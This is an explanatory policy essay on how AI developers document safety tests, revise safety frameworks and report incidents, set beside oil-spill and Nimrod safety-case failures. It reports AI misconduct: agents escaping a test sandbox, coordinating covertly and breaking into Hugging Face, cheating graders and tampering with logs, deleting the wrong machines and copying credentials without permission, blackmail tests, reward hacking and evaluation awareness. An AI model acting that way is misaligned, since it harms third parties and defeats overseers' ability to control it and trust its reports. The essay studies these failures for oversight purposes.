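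Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons but didn't include an example in its documentation. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, and those abilities imply very different dangers.

### Two omissions that changed the picture

OpenAI's virology result shows how the choice of method can hide a difference between models. The older o1 matched o3 on the easier version of the test but scored 35% to o3's 44% on the harder version, which the test's makers recommend.

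The harder version can separate two models that differ only slightly in knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that each question has five statements and the model must judge all of them correctly. A model that is right about each statement 81% of the time, independently of the others, will answer 35% of the questions correctly (0.81^5). At 85% per statement it will answer 44%, so an improvement of four points per statement raises the score by nine points. A model that has to pick only one correct statement can succeed without knowing much about the rest.

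OpenAI was less at fault than the example might suggest. It stated which version it had used, and the test's makers published their recommended method only after the o3 report came out. The two versions also had slightly different questions, which may account for part of the difference. But OpenAI did not explain what the easier format might conceal, as it did for the test on laboratory protocols, which it had made harder by asking for written answers. A template could not have included a method that was still unpublished, but a question about the consequences of the chosen format might have prompted a warning.

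The omission in Google DeepMind's report was arguably more serious. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the same chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of that test. Even so, a biosecurity official would draw quite different conclusions from learning that a model is about as good as an expert than from learning that it is somewhat better than the last model. One extra field in a template would have provided the expert scores.

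### Reports from 2026

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives results for the virology test in its recommended form, along with an expert score. Muse Spark scored 49.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%, both well above the expert score. Meta ran the test on both models itself, so the comparison is more reliable than any between the 2025 reports. The report also gives the number of questions in several tests and explains when Meta used a version of the model trained not to refuse requests.

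Details such as the treatment of refusals can change a reported score. On a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, GPT-5.4 refused 11.2% of the questions. Meta excluded these questions and reported a score of 81.0%, but counting the refusals as wrong answers would have lowered it to about 72%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model knows, and because Meta reported the refusal rate, readers can calculate the lower score themselves.

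Readers can sometimes check whether a difference in method affects a comparison between models. Meta compared Muse Spark's 65.4% on a set of hacking challenges with the 93.0% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used only 37 of the 40 challenges. If Claude Opus 4.6 had failed the other three, it would still have scored 86%, so leaving them out didn't change which model scored higher.

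These practices match several STREAM criteria, but STREAM may not have caused them, since SecureBio, which recommends the harder virology test, was one of Meta's advisers. One company's report is also weak evidence about the industry. Finding out how common the improvements are would require repeating Reed and colleagues' comparison on a set of 2026 reports.

Outside testers have started to publish their own reports. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biological questions, so the results reflect the model's abilities rather than the filters. STREAM calls for this information. SecureBio has also adopted AEF-1, a common standard for assessments that it developed with other testing organisations, and has published an account of how it meets the requirements. A tester has less reason than a developer to play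 down a bad result, but it may depend on the developer for access to the next model.

McCaslin and colleagues describe another proposed format, Audit Cards, which record the circumstances of a test, such as the computing power and data available to the testers and who reviewed their work. A low score is less reassuring if the testers had little access. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes "a permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist", which combines reported results with data from test runs and information about the benchmarks. Developers may find a permissive standard easier to adopt, but readers can infer less from a blank field because nobody had to fill it in.

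### Scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored everything 13 AI companies had published against 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the reporting of misuse. Companies earned a point for each adequate disclosure and averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies disclosed the least about what went into their models. On average they earned 27% of the points for data, computing power and other resources, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its distribution and use. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the test questions may do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

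The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Some of the decline clearly reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. But only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the researchers made several others stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". The decline therefore reflects both less disclosure and stricter criteria, and the averages alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

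The change from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence about templates, because the indicators were the same in both years. In 2023 the researchers searched for information that companies had already published, while in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report addressing every indicator. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company assessed in both years disclosed something new.

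This is perhaps the closest thing to a trial of a template on AI developers. It suggests that companies are willing to publish some facts but don't think to, or don't bother to, until somebody asks. However, there was no control group, and the participants were volunteers who knew their scores would be public. Some of the new information was also easy to give, such as that the company had not used human workers to create training data.

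The number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025, when the researchers contacted 23 companies. One company replied that its team was too busy, and another that it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers searched for the information themselves to score six of the companies that had not submitted reports. Companies could also stop using the EU's voluntary template for monitoring plans, and the authorities may not have a research team to find the missing information.

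The 2025 edition added seven indicators on monitoring after release. They cover rewards for finding flaws, a process for reporting them, legal protection for outside researchers, security incidents, misuse incidents, coordination with governments, and user feedback. None concerns how the company samples conversations, which values trigger an alert, or what staff do next, so a company could earn all seven points without a usable monitoring plan.

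### Scores for agents and dangerous-capability tests

Safety information is especially scarce for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or updating customer records with limited human involvement. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in 45 fields of information for each of 30 agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with about 8% of the other fields. For 25 agents, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests.

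A report on the underlying model can't fully replace one on the agent, because dangerous behaviour can arise when a developer combines the model with tools, memory and permission to act. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards. Business products had 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chatbots. One reason is that companies selling tools for building agents often leave safety measures to their customers.

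Staufer and colleagues also wrote "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they could confirm that a feature was absent, and "Not applicable" when the question didn't fit. Developers could use the same labels in their own templates. Like the field for deaths in the clinical trial registry, these labels let readers distinguish missing information from a confirmed absence.

A broad audit can rate a company's documentation more favourably than a close one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July table covering seven companies, rates the detail of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing for Claude Opus 4 as high and lists more than ten evaluations. According to Reed and colleagues, the system card reporting that testing met fewer than half of the applicable STREAM criteria for any one benchmark. Both judgements can be right,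 because Anthropic ran many tests but a reader would have struggled to check some of the individual results. The tests also included one outside STREAM's scope, a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons.

The same table lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1. A short list is enough to find that kind of gap. The Future of Life Institute extended the table to eight companies in November 2025 and recorded more about methods, such as which hacking tools one model could use during its cybersecurity tests.

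### Safety frameworks that change

Published ratings of safety frameworks soon go out of date, because they describe a framework at one moment and a developer can weaken a commitment after receiving credit for it. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most thorough rating so far scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. METR's catalogue of the elements that frameworks have in common has the same limitation.

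Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive versions one commitment at a time. For eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes, the developer had published some account of its changes, such as a list or an announcement. The developers did not identify 118 of the changes (30%) at all. For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not what had changed or in which direction.

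Zhu counted 306 existing commitments that changed materially across twelve revisions, four of which xAI made without any account of the changes. Of these commitments, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document, although developers also added 173 new ones. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a substantial acceleration. The next version referred only to "historical rates", omitting the figure that had made the threshold possible to check. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, which would have led readers who relied on the announcement to expect a more precise threshold.

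Longer explanations did not seem to help readers identify changes much. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unidentified, but eight revisions are too few to establish this firmly. The best format was a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic published one for a small revision of its framework, which showed all five material changes, whereas its written summaries left two unclear. Anthropic published no marked-up copy for its largest revision, and readers could not clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes from its explanation.

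Regulators could require marked-up copies whatever the document's format, as with annual reports, and software can produce them easily. Readers would still have to work out which edits matter, so Zhu proposes that developers also list each material change and its direction. The EU's code and California's law require developers to explain revisions, but neither requires such a list.

### Risks that developers reported without a common list

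These lists had no place for some important disclosures. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included two new kinds of assessment, one of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and one of the model's possible welfare. The alignment assessment included the blackmail test. The system card also described reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without achieving the task's purpose.

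STREAM did not exist at the time, and its first version still has no question about blackmail or reward hacking. The transparency index had general indicators for risks, with examples such as bias and disinformation, so a company could have earned those points without looking for the behaviour that Anthropic found. This is good evidence that developers should have room to report what they discover, and a good reason to doubt that a list written a year earlier would have included the right questions.

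Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, poses an even harder problem for fixed lists. Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had observed in any model. Meta then examined 20 evaluations and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model.

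If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every other safety score in the report may be too favourable. None of STREAM's 28 criteria or the transparency index's 100 indicators covers evaluation awareness, so a developer could satisfy all of them without disclosing whether its model behaves this way. Meta nevertheless acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make an evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

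These topics soon moved from free prose into tables. Meta's summary tables compare several models on evaluation awareness and on agentic misalignment, which includes behaviour such as resisting replacement. On the misalignment test, Muse Spark scored 47.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Readers can see at once that two models stand out, which would be much harder if each developer had described its own experiment. But the zeros do not prove that those models are safe, since a model may behave well because it has recognised a published test.

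Meta also kept an open-ended section, which covers the model's personality, its unprompted expressions of emotion and the patterns its conversations settle into. Some of this may have little to do with safety, but nobody can be sure in advance which observations will matter, and the material takes up only a small part of a report of more than 150 pages.

The successes of free-form reporting are easier to find than its failures. Anyone can read the section on blackmail that Anthropic added, but if another developer noticed something similar and left it out, there would be no blank field to alert readers to the omission. These examples therefore show that open sections can reveal new risks, but not that they usually do. Meta's disclosure was also only partly due to its own initiative, since its framework already covered loss of control over AI and an outside organisation had found the evaluation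 awareness.

### Who writes the list and who scores it

Scoring documents against a checklist is partly circular. A developer that uses STREAM's template will score well against the STREAM criteria, just as the medical students did better on the guideline their writing tool was based on. All three researchers who compared the 2025 reports had also helped write the checklist.

A developer earns no points for a serious warning about something the checklist doesn't cover. Suppose one developer answers 80 of 100 questions, while another answers 60 and adds a section on a new way its model evades supervision. The first will rank higher, even if the second has disclosed the most important fact in either document. Researchers could avoid this problem by starting with something other than a checklist. For example, they could take incidents that occurred after the documents were published and check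 whether the documents warned of them.

The result also depends on what counts as one change. Zhu finds that readers can't clearly identify 64% of changes if each commitment counts separately, or 49% if changes in the same section count as one. The first figure is more useful to a reader who cares about a particular commitment, and the second to a reader who wants to know which sections of a framework to reread.

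Scorers disagree too, although the audits measured this in different ways.

| Audit | Who scored the documents | Recorded disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Two analysts separately for most tests, then all three authors together | A majority vote settled a few cases |
| Wan and colleagues | Two team members separately | 138 of 1,300 scores |
| Staufer and colleagues | One expert, with a review by at least one other | 37 of 1,350 fields |
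| Zhu | AI models and the author | Two other AI models chose the same code for about 76% of a small sample of disclosure judgements |

The two scorers for the transparency index agreed on 89.4% of the scores, but chance alone would produce some of that agreement. Before companies replied, the average score was about 31 out of 100. Two people who each awarded points at random 31% of the time would agree on about 57% of the scores (0.31² + 0.69²). The scorers therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is good, but their remaining disagreements could still change the ranking of companies with similar scores.

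Zhu's results need more caution because no second person coded the changes independently. AI models did much of the coding, and Zhu wrote the rules and made the final decisions. Agreement on whether developers had announced a change fell below a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. But most disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or only partial, and using the other AI models' judgements changed the overall rates by only a few percentage points.

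An answer may also be missing because the scorers didn't find it. For the six companies that submitted no reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for the same information as the human team. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the team had missed, and on eight it missed material that the team had found. Companies could also reply to their first scores. Their replies raised the average score by 9.71 points by correcting mistakes and adding disclosures, without making the models any safer.

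Audits can disagree even about simple facts. The Future of Life Institute's July table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's report as including human baselines and comparisons with other AI models, but Reed and colleagues found no human expert scores in it. The two audits may have considered different versions of the report or different tests. A template that required a page number for each answer would make such disagreements easier to resolve.

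### High scores and uncontrolled risks

Even a score that everyone agrees on measures how well a company reports, not how safe its products are. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM does not assess the quality of the tests or of the developer's conclusions about risk. A developer could meet most of the criteria by fully describing a weak test, or a good test that its model failed.

Meta reported that Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of harmful requests on one test of AI agents, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also explained that the product did not yet let the model use the outside tools that most of the test's attacks require. An auditor should give Meta credit for publishing both, but a customer who later connects the model to a company's email should be worried by the 26.0% rate.

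Known security problems also affect both open and secretive developers. Staufer and colleagues found reported incidents or security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, including Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and Manus, which had information in just one. Customers therefore can't use the number of completed fields as a measure of safety. These cases can't show whether disclosure makes incidents more or less likely, because popular products attract more attention from security researchers.

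## Cases in which documents missed or revealed a serious risk

Audits count what a document contains, usually before anyone knows which omissions will matter. After an accident, investigators can reread the document knowing which risk was real, and they can sometimes find out why its writers missed that risk.

### Oil-spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP blew out, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for months. Companies that wanted to drill deepwater wells there had to submit a spill response plan. Congressional staff compared the plans of BP and four other large companies. *Statement of Chairman Edward J. Markey (D-MA)* (Markey, 2010), which opened a hearing that June, reported that the five plans were 90% identical. Four discussed protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for millions of years. Three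 gave a phone number for the same marine scientist, who had died in 2005, according to the Press Herald.

The companies had all used the same contractor. *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2010) reports their executives' argument that the plans were bound to look alike because the companies relied on the same emergency resources. The argument has some merit. If five companies would call on the same boats, their plans should list the same boats, and a regulator can check the list once instead of five times. But shared resources don't explain the plans' references to walruses, and the executives conceded that the plans needed updating.

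BP's oil spill response plan, dated June 2009, had federal approval. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from an association of public employees, describes the plan as almost 600 pages long and made up largely of lists, phone numbers and blank forms. In a chapter on the worst possible spill, BP promised that enough people and equipment would arrive within hours. The plan had nothing on stopping a blowout in deep water or tracking oil below the surface. ExxonMobil's plan had a 40-page appendix on dealing with the media and nine pages on removing oil.

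The shared format was partly to blame, because it let one contractor's mistakes spread to several companies. It also left out the most important question, which was how each company would stop a blowout at the depth of its own wells. If the format had included that question, BP would have had to write an answer or leave a conspicuous gap. Requiring a source and a date for information about local wildlife would probably have kept the walruses out of the plan. But better questions would also have needed more careful review, because the government approved BP's plan with mistakes that any attentive reader could have found.

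### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case written specifically for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

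The document took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. In a later speech at the oil industry's *Piper 25* conference, he said outsourcing the work had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it clearly wasn't.

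The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so drawing up the safety case became a paperwork exercise. A good record is some evidence of safety, but less than it seems. An accident with a 5% chance of happening each year has a 21% chance of not happening in 30 years (0.95^30). The Nimrod had also been modified over those years, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks these modifications introduced, including the one for air-to-air refuelling. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes earlier incidents as potential warnings.

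The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were free to design their own format, as supporters of bespoke formats recommend, and had enough time and money, but they set out to support a conclusion they already held. A compulsory list of every modification and the hazards it introduced might have drawn their attention to the refuelling system, though they might have filled it in as carelessly as they wrote the rest. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave also found faults, including bureaucratic length, in a significant proportion of the Ministry of Defence's safety cases.

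The failures of the oil companies' copied plan and the Nimrod's bespoke safety case had much the same cause. People who are sure that an accident won't happen have little reason to work on a document about it, whatever its format. Markey accused the oil industry and its regulator of having put the chance of an undersea disaster at zero.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, staff had switched off some safeguards and run the models as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in an attempt to do well on the test. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity,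 as OpenAI explained in a technical report that August.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. It rated Sol's cybersecurity abilities as High, one level below Critical, under OpenAI's safety framework. According to the card, Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of an attack, but in tests could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Within four days, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

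The card may still have been right about Sol, because the research model carried out most of the work. Model reports normally accompany a release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model. A rule that requires a report with every new product does not cover a more powerful system that stays inside the company. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks are meant to fill that gap, but the public can't read them.

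The card did contain a warning about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had simulated its own employees' coding work and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than its predecessor. Level 3 means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them. In another, it copied login credentials to a different machine without permission to keep a job running. The card emphasised that such behaviour was rare and recommended that people supervise the model during long tasks.

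So readers had one measure of what Sol could do in an attack and another of how often it exceeded its instructions in ordinary coding. They had no estimate of how likely agents were to leave a test environment, which depends on that capability, that tendency and how secure the environment is.

An outside test had a similar gap. METR (2026) estimated how long a task Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Sol cheated so much that discarding those attempts left an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The cheating made the result unreliable, but it was not the subject of the test, which mainly measured capabilities. The table compares the public documents with what was happening inside OpenAI.

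| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Public document |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission | |
| 26–27 June | A security alert reveals the messages; staff decide that the test can continue | METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 5–7 July | After another alert, staff shut down the service that the agents had misused; tests resume | |
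| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again | GPT-5.6 system card |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack by an AI agent |
| 19–21 July | New alerts lead OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI's announcement |

None of the six points that the system card presents as most important concerns the events of May, June or early July. OpenAI was not necessarily hiding them. Its technical report states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. A compulsory field for every known failure of containment since the last report, in any model, might have made the card's writers ask the security staff, but it would not have helped if the staff considered the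 events unimportant, as those on call apparently did on 27 June.

That decision is an example of the weak response planning that practitioners had described to the US government's researchers. The alert on 27 June worked, and staff traced its cause two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has since adopted a more definite rule, under which staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company believes its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it designed that monitoring knowing what had gone wrong.

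### Which authorities received a report

The break-in became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI announced it. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why some incidents need not be reported under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

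Arnold and Llerena think the second of the three requirements was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. It was unclear from the facts then public whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest to establish, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Requiring all three makes a report much less likely. If each had an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be 22%.

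The rule also requires developers to know things they usually learn from an investigation, such as whether a model meant to deceive them. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on simpler signs, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. The required report is so short that a company could send many with little effort. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so their laws have the same gap.

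OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require the developer to routinely share what it learned with other companies. Other developers can therefore remain exposed to the same failure even after the regulator has been notified.

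GovAI recommends extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Reports on near misses would have been more useful than a report on the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public. The unauthorised internet access in May and the compromised service in early July both seem to qualify. A regulator that received a report on either could have asked OpenAI what it had changed before resuming its tests.

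Few people now defend the law's scope. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have accepted an earlier, broader bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI asking for stricter rules. An event that doesn't have to be reported can still have legal consequences. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, blaming the break-in on a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

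### What outside reviewers discovered

The most revealing documents about the break-in had no prescribed format. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Fortune (2026), it has 91 pages, compared with 37 in the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

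In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to obtain the solutions. The reviewers found more worrying behaviour in about 1,200 agents, which were each supposed to be working alone but had used the unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together on how to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs.

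A developer that thinks its agents only wanted the answers may respond by hiding the answers better. If the agents were also trying to deceive the grading system, the developer has reason to doubt its other test results too. OpenAI confirmed in its own report that agents tried to mislead the automatic graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and no attempt that altered the records its monitors rely on.

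California's incident report would not have required any of this. A company could fill in the report's few fields accurately by writing little more than that agents had broken into another firm's systems during a security test. The review also provided evidence on whether the agents had used deception, which Arnold and Llerena could not settle in July. The review appeared 16 days after Snow told the hearing that no report was due.

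OpenAI's technical report revealed another cause that a standard form would probably have missed. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which can make such behaviour more common. A developer can act on both findings by removing impossible tasks and checking what it rewards.

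But a free format did not guarantee a complete investigation. OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July, so the figures for the message board leave out the messages of May and June. Those appear in OpenAI's own report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises as a series of missed warnings. GovAI considers the voluntary investigations of recent incidents useful but too limited to answer some important questions. This investigation also followed a break-in that had attracted worldwide attention, and a company is much less likely to invite outsiders to spend six days on an unpublicised near miss.

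### What single cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. The Gulf plans show that five large companies and a regulator can accept a plan with obvious mistakes in it. The Nimrod case shows that a bespoke argument can miss the main danger even after years of work. Cases can also show how a failure came about, which a count of completed fields can't. The alert of 27 June is an example, because an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had a monitoring system would have recorded that it did.

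Accidents are a poor guide to how often each format fails, because people rarely investigate a plan that worked. In a hypothetical case, 900 companies use a template, 100 use a bespoke format, and 1% of each group's documents miss a serious risk that later causes an accident. Someone who collects accidents will find nine with a template and one with a bespoke document, and may conclude that templates are far more dangerous, even though both formats fail at the same rate. The two reports on the Hugging Face break-in are not separate tests of bespoke documents, because both concern the same event.

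Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". Judging the decision of 27 June fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts staff had received and how many had turned out to be harmless. Continuing the test may have been an understandable mistake if there had been hundreds of such alerts, but would be much harder to excuse if there had been only three.

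The hindsight objection is weaker for the Gulf plans. PEER said its criticism was "not just an exercise in hindsight", and it was largely right, because a reader in 2009 could have seen that the plan listed walruses and never explained how to stop a deepwater blowout. The Nimrod case is somewhere in between. An engineer could have studied the refuelling system before the accident, but the fatal hazard is easier to pick out among the many in an old aircraft once investigators have identified it.

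## Combining fixed fields with system-specific sections

A required question about stopping a deepwater blowout would have improved the Gulf spill plans, and a compulsory list of modifications might have improved the Nimrod's safety case. Neither requirement would have standardised the rest of the document. Some formats already combine fixed and flexible parts. Banks' Pillar 3 reports include tables of both kinds, and every European risk management plan for a medicine has a heading for missing information, where the company writes its own entries. AI regulators and researchers have proposed other combinations, and some are in use.

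### Reasons for blanks and a search for unlisted risks

A blank field can mean that nothing happened, that nobody checked, or that the developer prefers not to say. Requiring a reason for every blank helps readers tell these apart. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has such a rule in several places. A developer must justify in the model report why its model had no independent outside evaluator, and if it departs from one of the code's listed security measures, it must explain how its alternative achieves the same objective. Incident reports may have gaps, as long as the developer records what it does not yet know. STREAM similarly calls for an explanation when a test has no human baseline.

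If a provider can't fill in a fixed field, it has to give a reason that a reader can check. "Not applicable" is hardly better than a blank. A regulator who reads "We do not record customers' languages but will start on 1 March" knows what data the provider lacks and when to ask again.

The EU also requires developers of general-purpose AI models to summarise their training data on a compulsory form. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of models released before 2 August 2025 must state and justify any gap they can't reasonably fill. Each section of the form has room for voluntary extra information.

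Early compliance was poor, and a rule about blank fields can't help if a company never publishes the form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although several had released updated models after the form appeared. The AI Office could not take enforcement action until August 2026, so the search mainly shows how companies treat a compulsory form before they can be fined.

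Optional boxes also do little to make developers look for risks that the headings leave out. The code requires developers to look for them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then compile their own list of other possible risks, using sources such as incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models. They must also run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour.

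The model report has to describe how the developer carried out this search. This is a useful safeguard because even a developer that reports no further risks must show where it looked.

### Safety cases with a fixed structure

A safety-case template fixes the steps of an argument but lets the developer supply the content. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". A statement such as "we tested the system with the best available methods" describes a process, and a developer could truthfully make it about a dangerous model.

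*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which a developer argues that its model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. It uses a common notation with three elements. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough or why several smaller claims add up to a larger one.

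The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into claims about known and new kinds of attack. For known kinds, it describes scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model lets someone without security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

Nobody can safely test on a real power station whether a model would help a novice attack it, so the developer substitutes puzzles in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. If the model can't raise a novice's score to an apprentice's level, the developer concludes that it can't provide such help in a real attack either. The template requires the developer to state the assumption behind each step. Most of these assumptions need supporting evidence,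 but a few have none in the template, such as the assumption that testers have considered every important reason why a test might understate the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Earlier research; review by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
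| The puzzles are a good substitute for real attacks | Trials with people of known skill; expert opinion | Testers have an incentive to choose puzzles the model does badly on |
| Testers got the best possible performance out of the model | Records of the tests; extra training on similar tasks | A hostile state may have better training data |
| Staff will notice and stop new kinds of attack | Monitoring; procedures for revising the safety case and for emergencies | Harm may come too quickly; the company has strong reasons not to withdraw the model |

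The steps would come in the same order for any model, but the scenarios, puzzles and thresholds would differ. A critic can therefore identify the exact step that fails, which is hard to do with 30 pages of free prose. The defeater column may be the most valuable part of the template, because people who believe their system is safe have to write down how they could be wrong, a kind of doubt that the Nimrod's safety case needed.

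The example treats each claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could use probabilities. A safety case can be fairly weak overall even when every step looks strong. If the four claims in the table were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66% (0.9^4).

Goemans and colleagues consider completeness perhaps the hardest problem, since a developer can't prove that it has thought of every scenario. The template requires the developer to defend its list of scenarios, but doesn't identify the missing ones. They present their work as a proof of concept, so it does not show whether developers who use the template find more risks.

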